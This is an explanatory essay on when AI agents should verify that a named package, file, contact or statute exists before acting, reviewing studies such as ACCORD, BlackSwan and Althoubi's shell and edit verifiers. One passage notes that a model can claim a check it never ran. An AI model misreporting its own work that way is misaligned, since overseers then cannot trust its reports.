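# When an AI agent should check that a named thing exists before acting on it

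## What a lookup is, and how acting on a wrong name goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a file editor, a mail client or a search engine. Much of its work depends on names, such as the package to install, the file to overwrite, the colleague to write to or the law to cite. Some of these names are wrong, perhaps because the user misremembered them, the model made them up, or the things they refer to have moved. Before acting, an agent can often detect a wrong name with a lookup, which is a read-only query that checks whether the named thing exists. But lookups take time and money, and many only confirm that a name was right, so people can reasonably disagree about when an agent should make one.

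Suppose a user tells an agent, "Install the CSV merge package, replace the old config file, send the contract to Dana, and cite the notice statute." A package is published code that other programmers can reuse, in this case to join tables stored as plain text (CSV files). The config file holds a program's settings. The notice statute is the law on how much warning one party must give before ending a contract, and the user wants it cited in the letter to Dana. Each request contains a reference, which is a name or identifier meant to pick out one thing. Resolving a reference means finding that thing, and the agent has not yet resolved any of the four.

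### The agent loop

A language model on its own "can only produce text" (*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System*, 2026). The software around it, called the harness, does everything else by carrying out the model's requests. The programmer Simon Willison describes an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025).

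The loop starts when the harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's instruction and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its sample tool call is a lookup that uses `ls` to list the files in a directory.

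The loop handles a lookup and an action the same way. Listing a directory and deleting it are both tool calls, and each requires at least one extra round trip between model and harness, according to *How tool use works* in Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude. The model can request a lookup, or the harness can run one automatically when a tool call arrives and block the call if the named thing doesn't exist.

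The model works from whatever the prompt contains. Willison's *How coding agents work* explains that models keep no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. A directory listing from forty steps ago therefore stays in the prompt word for word, even if the directory has since changed. But once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may not preserve an exact file path.

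### Where the names come from

Tools need exact arguments, so an agent has to turn a phrase like "the CSV merge package" into a string such as `csv-merge`. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, analyse each argument as a source plus a transformation. The source is a stretch of the conversation or a default value in the tool's description, and the transformation copies it, reformats it or infers something new from it. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating practice conversations in tool use, also labels every argument with the origin of its value, which can be the starting state, an earlier tool's output, an earlier user message or the model itself.

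The three most important sources of names are the user, earlier tool output, and the model's memory, meaning what training left in its weights. A single argument can combine these sources. The user supplies the name "Dana", but Dana's email address comes from a contact search if the agent ran one, and otherwise from the model. For the config file, the harness may supply the directory (Codex puts the current working directory into the prompt at the start), while the model supplies a likely file name. The package name and statute number will probably come from memory alone unless the agent searches for them.

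Many names that a model recalls from memory are right, because it has seen popular packages and famous statutes many times. A name recalled from memory that refers to nothing is a hallucinated name. But a model can also supply a real name that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a weather tool that requires a location. Given only the question "What's the weather?", a model may fill in New York. Checking that the location exists would not catch this error, because New York is a real place.

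A finished tool call doesn't show whether the model copied an address from the contacts or made it up, since both are strings in the same field. Many harnesses do check the form of arguments. The "strict" setting in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, for example, guarantees that a call matches the tool's schema, the formal description of which arguments it takes and of what type. That rules out a missing address or a number where text belongs, but not a well-formed address that belongs to no one. The guide also advises developers to use code to pass identifiers the program already has, rather than let the model fill them in. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) uses a prompt instruction never to make up missing IDs, paths or dates. This is a weaker safeguard than passing the identifier in code, because it depends on the model following the instruction.

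### Four names and their lookups

To look up the package, the agent queries a registry, the authoritative list of names of one kind. The registry for Python packages is PyPI, the Python Package Index. A query for one project returns its files and their upload dates, or a "not found" error. According to PyPI's *Index API*, the index ignores capitalization and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as equal, so `CSV_Merge` reaches the same project as `csv-merge`, but `csvmerge` does not. If the agent skips the lookup and nobody has registered the name, the installer stops with an error. If a stranger has registered it, the installer fetches the stranger's code and finishes normally.

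A directory listing does the same job for the config file. Suppose the folder holds `settings.yaml` and `settings.old.yaml`. The user's "old config file" could be the one in use, now out of date, or the one with "old" in its name, and a write to either will succeed. Many file tools also accept a write to a path that does not exist and create a new file there. The program then keeps reading its old settings, and the user wonders why nothing has changed.

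A request to send Dana the contract calls for a contact search. If the mail tool accepts only saved contacts, an unsaved name produces an error. If it accepts any address, the model may build one from the company's usual pattern, and the message then either bounces, perhaps after the agent has finished, or reaches a different Dana. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) discuss the same problem using a request to "email Alex about the launch". They call it an entity binding failure, meaning that the agent picks the right tool but applies it to the wrong target. They also note that such requests tend to contain more than one reference. In the request about Dana, "the contract" is also a reference, and there may be both a draft and a signed copy.

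The agent can look up the statute in the official code, the government's compilation of the laws in force. When the agent puts a section number into a letter, no program checks the number, so the letter can cite a section that does not exist or one about something else. The mistake stays in the letter until a reader checks the citation.

### Success, clean failure and silent failure

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) sorts such outcomes into three classes, devised for experiments on shell commands and code edits. The target, *T*, is the effect an action should have, and *R* is the effect it does have.

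- Success: *R* matches *T*.
- Clean failure: something refuses the action, or the action has no effect, and the agent receives a signal from which it can recover.
- Silent failure: the action takes effect, *R* differs from *T*, and no error appears.

When an installer can't find a package, it fails cleanly, and recovery is simple. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the harness returns the error text with a flag marking the call as failed, and the model can correct the name on its next pass through the loop. The guide recommends error messages that explain what went wrong and what to try next. A "No such package" error is more useful to the model if it also lists a few similar names.

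Sending a contract to the wrong Dana is a silent failure. It looks like a success to the agent because the mail tool returns "sent" whichever Dana receives it. An experimenter can detect the error by checking the result against *T*, which they fixed before the trial, but a working agent has no copy of *T*. The agent's closing message to the user ("I've sent the contract to Dana") is generated from the same tool output, so it doesn't confirm that the right Dana received the contract.

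Whether a wrong name fails cleanly depends on the tool as much as on the name. A wrong path causes a clean failure in an editor that only opens existing files, but a silent one in an editor that creates missing files. A check can also cause a failure by raising a false alarm, which means rejecting a correct name. In Althoubi's scheme, this is a clean failure because the agent loses a step but nothing is damaged, though an agent that keeps getting false alarms may never finish the job.

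### What a lookup can answer

"Check the name first" can mean checking whether the thing exists, whether it is the one the user meant, or whether it is unchanged since someone last looked. A yes to each question would require the following for the four names.

| Reference | Does it exist? | Is it the one meant? | Is it still as it was? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CSV merge package | PyPI lists a project under the name | It is the tool the user had in mind | Its maintainers have not abandoned it, and PyPI has not blocked it |
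| The old config file | The path appears in the directory listing | It is the file the user wants replaced | Nobody has changed it since the agent read it |
| Dana | The contacts include a Dana | This Dana is the one who should get the contract | The address still belongs to this Dana |
| The notice statute | The official code has a section with that number | The section covers notice for this kind of contract | The legislature has not amended or repealed it |

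Existence is the easiest of these for a program to test, since a registry or file system can usually return a yes or no. Identity is harder. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, approach it through presupposition, which is what a speaker takes for granted. Anyone who says "send the contract to Dana" presupposes that exactly one Dana fits. A lookup can confirm that claim, refute it or leave it open, depending on what the search tool returns. A full list of matches confirms the claim if it contains one Dana and refutes it if it contains two. A result that shows one Dana but gives the total as two also refutes it. A tool that returns only the first match leaves the claim open, because its output can look the same whether the contacts include one Dana or five.

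Even if the full contact list has only one Dana, the user may have meant a Dana who was never saved. When no read-only query can settle the question, Zhao and colleagues say the agent should ask the user. They also allow it to act and tell the user about the doubt, as long as the user can still undo the action.

Even when a name passes the other two tests, the thing it refers to may have changed. Since August 2025, PyPI (2025) has included a project's status in its responses to such queries. The status can be active, archived (its maintainers expect no further updates) or quarantined (generally unsafe, so PyPI will not offer it for installation). Files change faster. Althoubi gives the example of an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has since shifted by one line. The file exists and is the right one, but the edit overwrites the wrong lines. A lookup shows only what was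 true when it ran, so one made long before the action may need repeating.

### Three views, and where they part

One view is that an agent should look up every name before acting on it. A second is that it should act first and look up a name only if a tool returns an error. A third is that it should look up a name when the expected benefit outweighs the effort. Which view is right depends on five points.

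1. How often names are wrong. If wrong names are rare, checking all of them is mostly wasted effort. Anyone who weighs gain against cost needs at least a rough figure, because a lookup pays for itself only above a certain chance of error, the break-even probability.
2. Whether models notice. An agent that checks selectively needs some sign of which names to doubt. If that sign is the model's own confidence, much depends on its calibration, that is, how well its stated confidence matches the share of cases in which it is right. A model that is as sure of its hallucinated names as of its real ones will skip the very lookups that matter.
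3. Whether errors show. Acting first is a sensible policy where wrong names fail cleanly. In the case of the statute there is no error to wait for.
4. What a lookup proves. A rule to check every name sounds thorough, but if the check covers only existence and the usual mistake is the wrong Dana, the agent can obey the rule and still send the contract to the wrong person.
5. What a lookup costs. Besides the extra round trip, its output lengthens a prompt that the harness will send again at every later step, and false alarms hold up work that was correct.

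## The case for checking every name first

A lookup is usually a much smaller burden than the mistake it can prevent. A contact search is one extra step, but nobody can take back a contract once the wrong Dana has read it. The difference is even larger for files and programs on the agent's own machine, where software can test whether a command exists in a few thousandths of a second, while rebuilding an overwritten config file might take an afternoon. People who want an agent to check every name accept that most lookups will only confirm a name that was right, but they think preventing the occasional mistake justifies the extra steps.

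Long tasks strengthen this argument. If each name has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, a task with *n* names has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of containing at least one wrong name. An agent that gets 99% of names right will make at least one mistake in about 40% of tasks with 50 names. If that mistake is silent, later steps build on it, and as Althoubi points out, the usual safeguards can miss it. Tests pass if they don't cover the damaged part of a file, and a system that undoes failed steps does nothing when no error appears.

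A rule to look up every name also avoids relying on the agent's judgement about which names to check, which comes from the same model that supplied them. The rule applies regardless of the model's confidence, and it is easy to audit because a reviewer can check the log for a lookup before each action.

Developers can put such a rule in the agent's prompt, where the model may ignore it, or build it into the harness. But a harness can only enforce checks that developers can program, and it is hard to program a check that a particular Dana is the one the user meant.

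### Telling the model to look first

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish prompt text for developers to copy. In *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a model from April 2025, OpenAI includes an instruction for agents to read the relevant files when they are unsure what a file contains or how a codebase is structured, and adds "do NOT guess or make up an answer". Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, includes a block named `investigate_before_answering` that begins "Never speculate about code you have not opened" and requires the model to read any file the user mentions before answering. The guide's sample text for running several tool calls at once also forbids guessing missing arguments.

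Neither company asks for a check every time. OpenAI's instruction applies when the agent is "not sure", and Anthropic's block lets the model make claims about code without investigating if it is "certain of the correct answer". Both exceptions make the check depend on the model's confidence, which a fixed rule was meant to avoid. A model that is certain of a file path it made up can skip the lookup and still follow its instructions.

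The rule for editing files has no such exception. The GPT-4.1 guide includes the prompt behind OpenAI's best score for that model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. One line requires the agent always to read the relevant file or section before editing it. With the config file, the read would fail if the path didn't exist. If the path led to the wrong file, the agent might notice from the settings before replacing them. A harness can enforce the same rule by blocking edits to any file the agent has not opened.

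It is hard to tell how much these instructions help. OpenAI reports that three reminders together (keep going, use tools instead of guessing, and plan) raised its SWE-bench Verified score by close to 20%, but gives no separate figure for the reminder about tools.

The advice has since moved away from blanket rules. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* still lists irreversible or high-impact actions among the cases where developers should prompt for verification, and *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommends blocks named `dependency_checks` and `verification_loop` for work that relies heavily on tools. OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, encourages the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them, and to stop before doing anything irreversible or destructive. It has no instruction to open files. Provencher, a member of the team behind Codex, argues more bluntly in *Rethinking skills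 and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* that a standing order to open each file first wastes space in the prompt and slows the agent.

According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company also removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. This is some evidence against fixed instructions, but little against lookups. The post's main example of a deleted rule is about code comments, not reading files. Provencher's reason for dropping the read-first rule is that GPT-6 Astra can work out for itself what it needs to read. If so, the written rule may be redundant, but the agent is still reading files.

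Anthropic doesn't rely on prompt text alone where a mistake would be expensive. Its guide includes a prompt block for agents that handle payments, but warns that the block "doesn't enforce anything", so a person should approve every call to a tool that can move money. A model can also report a check it never made, so the block tells the model to say it did a check only if a tool result in the same session showed that check before the action.

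### A second model that checks each change

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave the checking to a separate model. Their harness detects writes, which are calls that change something, such as placing an order or deleting an email. It can often identify them by the type of web request, and otherwise a model sorts the available calls once in advance. When the main agent proposes a write, the harness holds it back while a second model, the verifier, checks it.

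1. It reads the user's request, the proposed write and the history of the task so far.
2. It picks out facts in the history that bear on the write, and makes read-only calls to find any that are missing.
3. It compares the write with each condition in the request, such as recipients, amounts and dates. It also looks for references that the agent has not resolved. The examples in its prompt include which "John" and which "meeting" the user means.
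4. It approves or rejects the write. After a rejection the main agent receives evidence, or a lookup to run, and proposes a new action.

With the contract, the verifier would search the contacts, find two Danas, and perhaps read the recent emails to see which one had been negotiating. ACCORD also adds two instructions to the main agent's prompt, to explore the environment before starting and to inspect contents instead of guessing them.

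The main test was AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps, including email and shopping, filled with a fictional user's data. For comparison, the same models also ran as ordinary agents that carry out each action immediately. With GPT-5-mini, ACCORD raised the share of completed tasks from 63.7% to 78.0% on the ordinary set and from 42.0% to 62.6% on a harder one. It also led the agent to make more read-only calls, about 40 by the tenth write on ordinary tasks, compared with 24 without ACCORD.

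New information seems to help an agent more than reconsidering does. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini critique and revise each write without checking the environment, completion on the ordinary tasks fell to 60.1%. They also had Claude Opus 4.6 sort 30 failed AppWorld runs by main cause. In 11 of them, the agent had never fetched a fact it needed. One example in their sorting guide is an agent that assumes a field is named `card_id` when the real name is `payment_card_id`. In another 10, more lookups would not have helped, because the agent had already fetched the right information and then overlooked it.

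Most of ACCORD's gain came from the two added instructions, not the verifier. With the instructions alone, GPT-5-mini completed 72.0% of ordinary tasks and 60.4% of harder ones, so the verifier contributed 6.0 of the 14.3 points gained on the ordinary set and only 2.2 of the 20.6 on the harder set. The instruction to inspect contents helped on its own, but the instruction to explore first slightly lowered completion on ordinary tasks, from 63.7% to 61.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that during an early survey the agent doesn't yet know what it will need, and that by the time it acts, the useful facts are many steps back. This favours checking a name just before using it over checking everything at the start.

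*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) later retested ACCORD as a comparison for its own method, BlackSwan. The researchers could find no public code for ACCORD as of late September 2026, so they rebuilt it from the published description. The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed without and with ACCORD in both sets of experiments.

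| Model | Tested by | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Jiang and colleagues | 63.7 → 78.0 | 42.0 → 62.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jiang and colleagues | 88.1 → 92.3 | 73.4 → 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Jiang and colleagues | 71.4 → 81.5 | 63.1 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Oh and colleagues | 72.4 → 79.4 | 58.4 → 63.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Oh and colleagues | 61.3 → 71.4 | 53.0 → 63.1 |
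| GLM-5.3-Flash | Oh and colleagues | 83.9 → 82.1 | 77.5 → 76.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Oh and colleagues | 23.2 → 14.9 | 12.2 → 8.6 |

On the one model that both groups tested, ACCORD helped both times, though by less in the rebuilt version. Two other models did worse with it. GLM-5.3-Flash completed only about three fewer tasks on each set, which could easily be chance. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, completed 14 fewer of the 168 ordinary tasks. The rebuilt version may differ from the original, and its builders had a competing method to promote. Still, a weak model could plausibly make a poor verifier, since it may misread the lookup's result.

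Oh and colleagues think the problem lies in how ACCORD's verifier looks for evidence. The verifier is prompted to approve a write if the evidence is inconclusive, and in their tests it rejected only 8.4% of proposed actions. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failed tasks, it never made a read-only call to the app where the mistake was.

BlackSwan makes the model list up to five specific ways the action could be wrong before it looks anything up. These can include choosing the wrong object, such as "a name that merely looks right". The model then tests each suspicion with read-only calls, and BlackSwan sends the action back if any is confirmed. With Qwen3.5-27B, BlackSwan completed 84.7% of the harder tasks, compared with 63.5% for ACCORD.

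Oh and colleagues also tested variations of the method, this time with the model's extended reasoning switched off. The model completed 81.6% of the harder tasks when it first wrote down what might be wrong with the action and then searched for evidence against it. It completed 76.0% when it first wrote down conditions that had to hold and then searched for support. When it wrote nothing down first, it completed about 73%, whether it searched for evidence against the action or for support.

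These results complicate the case for checking every name, because an agent can check diligently and still check the wrong thing. Oh and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to split last night's dinner bill among the attendees. The agent confirms the amount and finds every guest on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. Checking that the names exist would not catch this mistake. In their AppWorld tests, the most common error was failing to make a required change, which leaves no proposed action whose names a verifier could check.

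Neither system blocks every action it flags. ACCORD lets a write through after a set number of rejections, and BlackSwan runs the last draft after three rewrites even if a suspicion remains. Both also cost more to run than the plain agent, and ACCORD costs 1.7 to 3.0 times as much.

### Limiting the model to a list

Sometimes the harness can make an unknown name impossible to write. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. With constrained decoding, software removes the tokens that can't lead to an entry on an approved list and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

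Suppose an agent's only tools with names beginning in `send_` are `send_email` and `send_invoice`. After writing `send_`, the model gives `message` a probability of 60%, `email` 30% and `invoice` 10%. Without intervention, it would most likely call `send_message`, which doesn't exist. The software sets the probability of `message` to zero, which raises `email` to 75% and `invoice` to 25%. This in effect checks the name before the model finishes writing it, so the model can't produce an unlisted name.

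Developers can already impose restrictions of this kind. The `allowed_tools` setting described in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 guide limits the model to a chosen subset of its tools, and developers can also attach a formal grammar that a tool's input must match. For classification tasks, Anthropic suggests an "enum" field, which lists every permitted value. Such a field could also list the files in a folder or the names in an address book.

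A list works best when it is short, complete and current, so it suits an agent's own tools well. But PyPI has far too many projects to send with each request, and files are created and deleted while the agent works.

A closed list can also hide an error that would otherwise be obvious. Suppose the Dana who should get the contract isn't in the contacts, but another Dana is. A model that can write any address might invent one, and the email would bounce. If the model must choose from the list, it will probably choose the other Dana, and the mail tool will report success. A developer can reduce this risk by adding a "none of these" entry, although the model still has to pick it.

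### Checking commands before they run

When a list is too long to give the model, the harness can let the model write freely and then check the result. Althoubi built a verifier that does this check for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It runs three checks without using a model.

- Syntax: it has the shell parse the command without running it (`bash -n`).
- Program: it searches the machine for the program the command names (`which`).
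- Options: it compares each option, such as `--recursive`, with a list taken from the program's help text and manual. If it can't extract any options for a program, it lets the command through.

Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from tldr, a hand-maintained collection of example commands, and altered commands to make four invalid sets of the same size. Each set had one type of error: a missing program, broken syntax, a nonexistent long option or a nonexistent short option. The full test set had 9,930 commands for 482 tools.

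| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program and syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, skipping ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The median check took 2.55 milliseconds once the verifier had stored a tool's options. All 198 false alarms came from the options check, which had failed to extract some real options from the help text. The search tool `grep`, for instance, accepts both `--color` and the British spelling `--colour`, but a verifier that had extracted only `--color` would flag `--colour` as unknown. Althoubi therefore proposes blocking commands that fail the syntax or program check, but only issuing a warning for unknown options.

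The benchmark's design partly explains these results. Althoubi describes the tests that labelled commands invalid as independent of the verifier, but both relied on `which` and `bash -n`, so perfect detection of missing programs and broken syntax was guaranteed. False alarms fell from 10.0% to 7.0% because the verifier stopped judging options made of a single dash and several letters. This didn't reduce detection on the benchmark because none of the artificial errors took that form, but some errors in real use might.

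How often the verifier's alarms are right also depends on how many of the commands are wrong. Four in five commands in the benchmark are invalid, so nearly every alarm is right. Suppose an agent gets only one command in 100 wrong. In 10,000 commands, the verifier would flag about 96 of the 100 wrong ones and about 690 correct ones, so roughly seven out of eight alarms would be false. An agent that receives so many false alarms may well learn nothing from them. The syntax and program checks don't have this problem, because they test the same thing the shell will test when it runs the command.

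Checking first adds little when a single command calls a missing program, because the shell won't run it and will report an error anyway. It helps mainly when a command has several parts. A script that moves the old files and then calls a missing program will stop halfway, with the files already moved. The shell experiment measured how well the verifier spots invalid commands, not how many of them would have done silent damage.

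### Edits that quote their target

The other half of Althoubi's study deals directly with silent damage. An agent that edits a file must specify where the change goes, either by line number, by the name of a function (a named block of code), or by quoting the text to replace.

Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and determined the correct result of each in advance. Althoubi then wrote the edits in different formats and altered the files slightly, by shifting lines or changing the indentation, as might happen between an agent reading a file and editing it. In the table, a "diff" is a standard format that quotes a few lines around each change. Edits in neither column mostly failed cleanly.

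| How the edit identifies its target | Correct after the file changed | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to quoted text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

After lines shifted by one, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error. Even in files that had not changed, 12.7% of edits by function name changed a different function with the same name.

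Quoted text works better because the tool has to find the quotation before it can make the edit. If the text has changed, the search finds nothing and the edit fails without changing the file. The format also helps enforce the read-before-edit rule, since an agent that has never opened a file is unlikely to quote it correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide describes an editing tool that works this way, with no line numbers and, by default, three lines of context on each side of a change. The tool prints "Done!" whether or not the edit worked, so the agent has to check for warnings above that line to notice a failure.

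Exact matching is safe but often fails, while accepting the closest match sometimes edits the wrong place. In edits with two separate parts, the closest match was wrong 39% of the time, with no error reported. Althoubi proposes a compromise, an algorithm called Robust-Apply.

1. If the quoted text is too short to identify a place reliably, refuse the edit.
2. Search for an exact match, then for a match that ignores differences in spacing. If there is a single match, apply the edit there.
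3. Otherwise, find the two most similar passages and score each for similarity, where 1 means identical.
4. Apply the edit at the better passage only if it scores at least 0.90 and beats the other by at least 0.20. If not, refuse.

The algorithm makes the edit if the best two passages score 0.94 and 0.60, but not if they score 0.94 and 0.81, because the second score is too close to the first. Two identical passages both score 1, so it doesn't make the edit then either.

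Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for the closest-match method. For every silent error it prevented, it refused about 20 edits that the closest-match method would have got right. Althoubi recommends the closest-match method when tests or a reviewer will catch a wrong edit, and Robust-Apply when nothing will. The agent may still be able to make a refused edit by reading the file again and quoting the current text, since exact matching applied every edit correctly in unaltered files.

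The same idea could protect other names. A mail tool could require both a full name and an address, and refuse to send unless the two belong to the same contact. A message would then reach the wrong person only if the agent gave a name and address that were both wrong but matched each other. Althoubi argues more generally that designers should prefer actions that include something to check and discourage those that don't, such as actions that give only a position in a file.

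### Artificial mistakes and real ones

Althoubi created all the invalid commands and altered files used in these experiments. Real agents may make different mistakes, and in different proportions. The only real model output Althoubi tested was 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model whose version the paper doesn't record, and all 51 were valid. With no errors in 42 commands, the true error rate for commands could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 7%. Because the sample contained no errors, it also can't show how many real errors the verifier would catch.

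Althoubi also did not run the checks inside working agents to see whether they recover after a blocked command or a refused edit, and names this as the next step. The tests ran on one Linux machine with Python files, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems. Althoubi also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the check, which is unsafe to assume for a registry where strangers can add names.

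Even a perfect check of this kind would cover only whether an action can be carried out as written. Althoubi is clear that it does not cover whether the action is a good idea. If an agent decides to delete a client's folder and picks the wrong client, the command will pass every test because its syntax is valid, its program and path exist, and its options are known.

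## The case for acting first and reading the error

A shell won't run a program that doesn't exist, and an installer can't fetch a package that nobody has published. In both cases the attempt shows whether the name was right. People who want agents to act first consider a separate lookup redundant, because the tool will check the name anyway when it carries out the action.

By a rough calculation, acting first saves tool calls when most names are right. Suppose that looking a name up first always takes two calls, one for the lookup and one for the action. An agent that acts first needs one call when the name is right and three when it is wrong: the failed attempt, a search for the right name and a second attempt. If one name in 20 is wrong, acting first takes an average of 1.1 calls per action, and it takes fewer calls than looking names up until half of them are wrong. This assumes that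 a failed attempt does no harm beyond the extra calls, which is true when a package is missing but not when a contract goes to the wrong person.

### Forgiveness and permission

Programmers had this argument long before AI agents existed. The Python glossary describes a style called "look before you leap", in which code tests whether an operation can succeed before attempting it. The opposite style is "easier to ask forgiveness than permission", which many people credit to Admiral Grace Hopper. Microsoft's *Idiomatic Python* (2016) describes it as doing what you expect to work and dealing with the error if one occurs. For example, a program in the first style checks that a file exists before opening it, while a program in the second opens the file straight away and includes separate instructions for a "file not found" error.

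Python programmers generally prefer to try an operation and handle the error if it fails, rather than check first. O'Reilly's *Error-Checking Strategies* gives four reasons: checks clutter the code for the ordinary case, they can repeat much of the operation's work, programmers may forget one, and the situation may change between the check and the attempt. The clutter is arguably worse for an agent, because every lookup lengthens its prompt.

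The comparison with programming is imperfect because a programmer knows which errors an operation can raise and writes the response to each in advance, while an agent's model has to interpret an error when it appears. Python also reliably raises an error when a program asks for a missing entry in a table, but a mail tool that accepts any address may return no error when the address doesn't exist.

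### The race between checking and acting

Python's glossary warns that checking before acting can create a race between the two steps. Its example, `if key in mapping: return mapping[key]`, tests whether a table contains an entry and then fetches it. If another part of the program removes the entry between those steps, the fetch fails despite the check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

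With the config file, the race could go like this.

1. The agent lists the folder and finds `settings.yaml`.
2. The model spends several seconds writing the new settings.
3. Meanwhile, a colleague renames that file and saves a different one as `settings.yaml`.
4. The agent writes to `settings.yaml`, destroys the colleague's new file and receives no error.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Atomicity for Agents* that a path is not a stable reference to a file. The computer resolves the path again each time it is used, so the check and the write can reach different files. If the colleague had simply deleted the file, an editor that only opens existing files would have raised an error whether or not the agent had checked first.

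The gap between lookup and action is long in agents because the model has to read the lookup's result and decide what to do next. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 simulated tasks involving banking, travel, office work and the messaging app Slack, and judged that 56 contained a step that relied on an earlier reading still being true. These are tasks where a change during the gap could cause a mistake, and the count doesn't show how often one happened. In the Slack tasks, the gap averaged 1.7 seconds. Merging the lookup and the action into a single tool cut it to 0.07 seconds by removing the model's turn in between. But the model needs that turn to notice problems such as two contacts named Dana, so merging only suits checks that software can judge alone.

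Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on web pages that changed while the model was deciding what to do. A pop-up might cover a button, a price might rise above the user's limit, or a login code might expire. Every agent failed on at least one type of change. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates hit whatever had moved there. Agents that referred to a named part of the page coped better with changes in layout, because the action typically failed if its target had disappeared. Neither approach helped when the price changed, because the "buy" button itself had not changed.

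These races make an early lookup less useful, but acting first doesn't prevent them. An agent that never listed the folder would have overwritten the colleague's file too. Jiang, Liu and colleagues recommend checking again just before the action. Their software records changes to the page while the model plans, and cancels the action if it finds any. This shortens the gap between check and action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. An edit that quotes the text it replaces is protected in a similar way, because it fails if that text has changed.

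It is hard to say how often such races spoil ordinary work. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of security research, lists only two papers on the subject, and both treat the race as a weakness an attacker could exploit.

### Mistakes that running the code exposes

Models that write code sometimes invent a function or even a whole library. When the code runs, it raises an error as soon as it reaches the invented name. The developer can pass the error back to the model, and a coding agent can read it and correct the name without help. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, calls this "a powerful form of fact checking for free". Prose, such as the letter to Dana, has no equivalent check. Developers often lose confidence in a model when they notice an invented name, but Willison thinks the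 real danger in code is a mistake that raises no error, and that developers should put their effort into testing what the code does.

In *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, the programmer Chris Krycho accepts this ranking but thinks the loss of confidence is reasonable. He argues that a model that gets something as basic as a function's name wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too. An agent that took this seriously would treat one wrong name as evidence that others might be wrong. After correcting an invented function, it would look up the rest of what it had recalled about the same library.

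*StateMirror* (2026) gives this some support. Of 4,398 runs by coding agents, 1,931 contained at least one hallucinated tool call, meaning a call that didn't fit the agent's actual environment. These calls tended to recur, averaging 5.3 in affected runs that failed and 3.1 in those that succeeded. The reported percentages imply that about 14% of affected runs solved their problem, compared with about 23% of the others. Harder problems could cause both the bad calls and the failures, but the pattern also held among problems that some runs solved and others didn't.

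Willison's argument also depends on the faulty line running. An invented function in code for a rare situation may go unnoticed for months, which is one reason he insists on testing by hand. And installing a package with an invented name raises no error if a stranger has since registered that name.

### One reply to an invented tool name

An agent's own tools are a good case for acting first, because the harness has the complete list and can reject an unknown name before anything happens. *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic* (Akash and Gupta, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) measured how often models call tools that don't exist, using tasks with several user turns from BFCL, the Berkeley benchmark for tool calling.

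Five versions of Claude 4, an earlier generation of Anthropic's models, invented no tool names in 2,599 calls. With 95% confidence, their true rate is at most 0.115%, or about one call in 870. The researchers also tested six sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), invented none. The rate reached 1.87% in the 14-billion model and fell to zero in the 32-billion one. The 1.7-billion model mostly invented names that resembled a real tool's name, while the 14-billion model mostly invented synonyms.

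Akash and Gupta then added software that checked each requested tool's name against the registry. If the name was missing, the software sent the model one structured "tool not found" reply and let it try again. Across the Qwen3 models, invented names fell from 14 in 973 calls to none in 945, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce.

The full reply listed the real tools, but a version without the list also worked, and the 8-billion-parameter model invented no names in 253 calls. Akash and Gupta conclude that the structure of the reply matters, not the list. This is probably because a harness normally describes every available tool in the prompt, so the model only needed to be told that its chosen name had failed. The test is small, though. At the average rate for the Qwen3 models, 253 calls would contain only three or four invented names to begin with.

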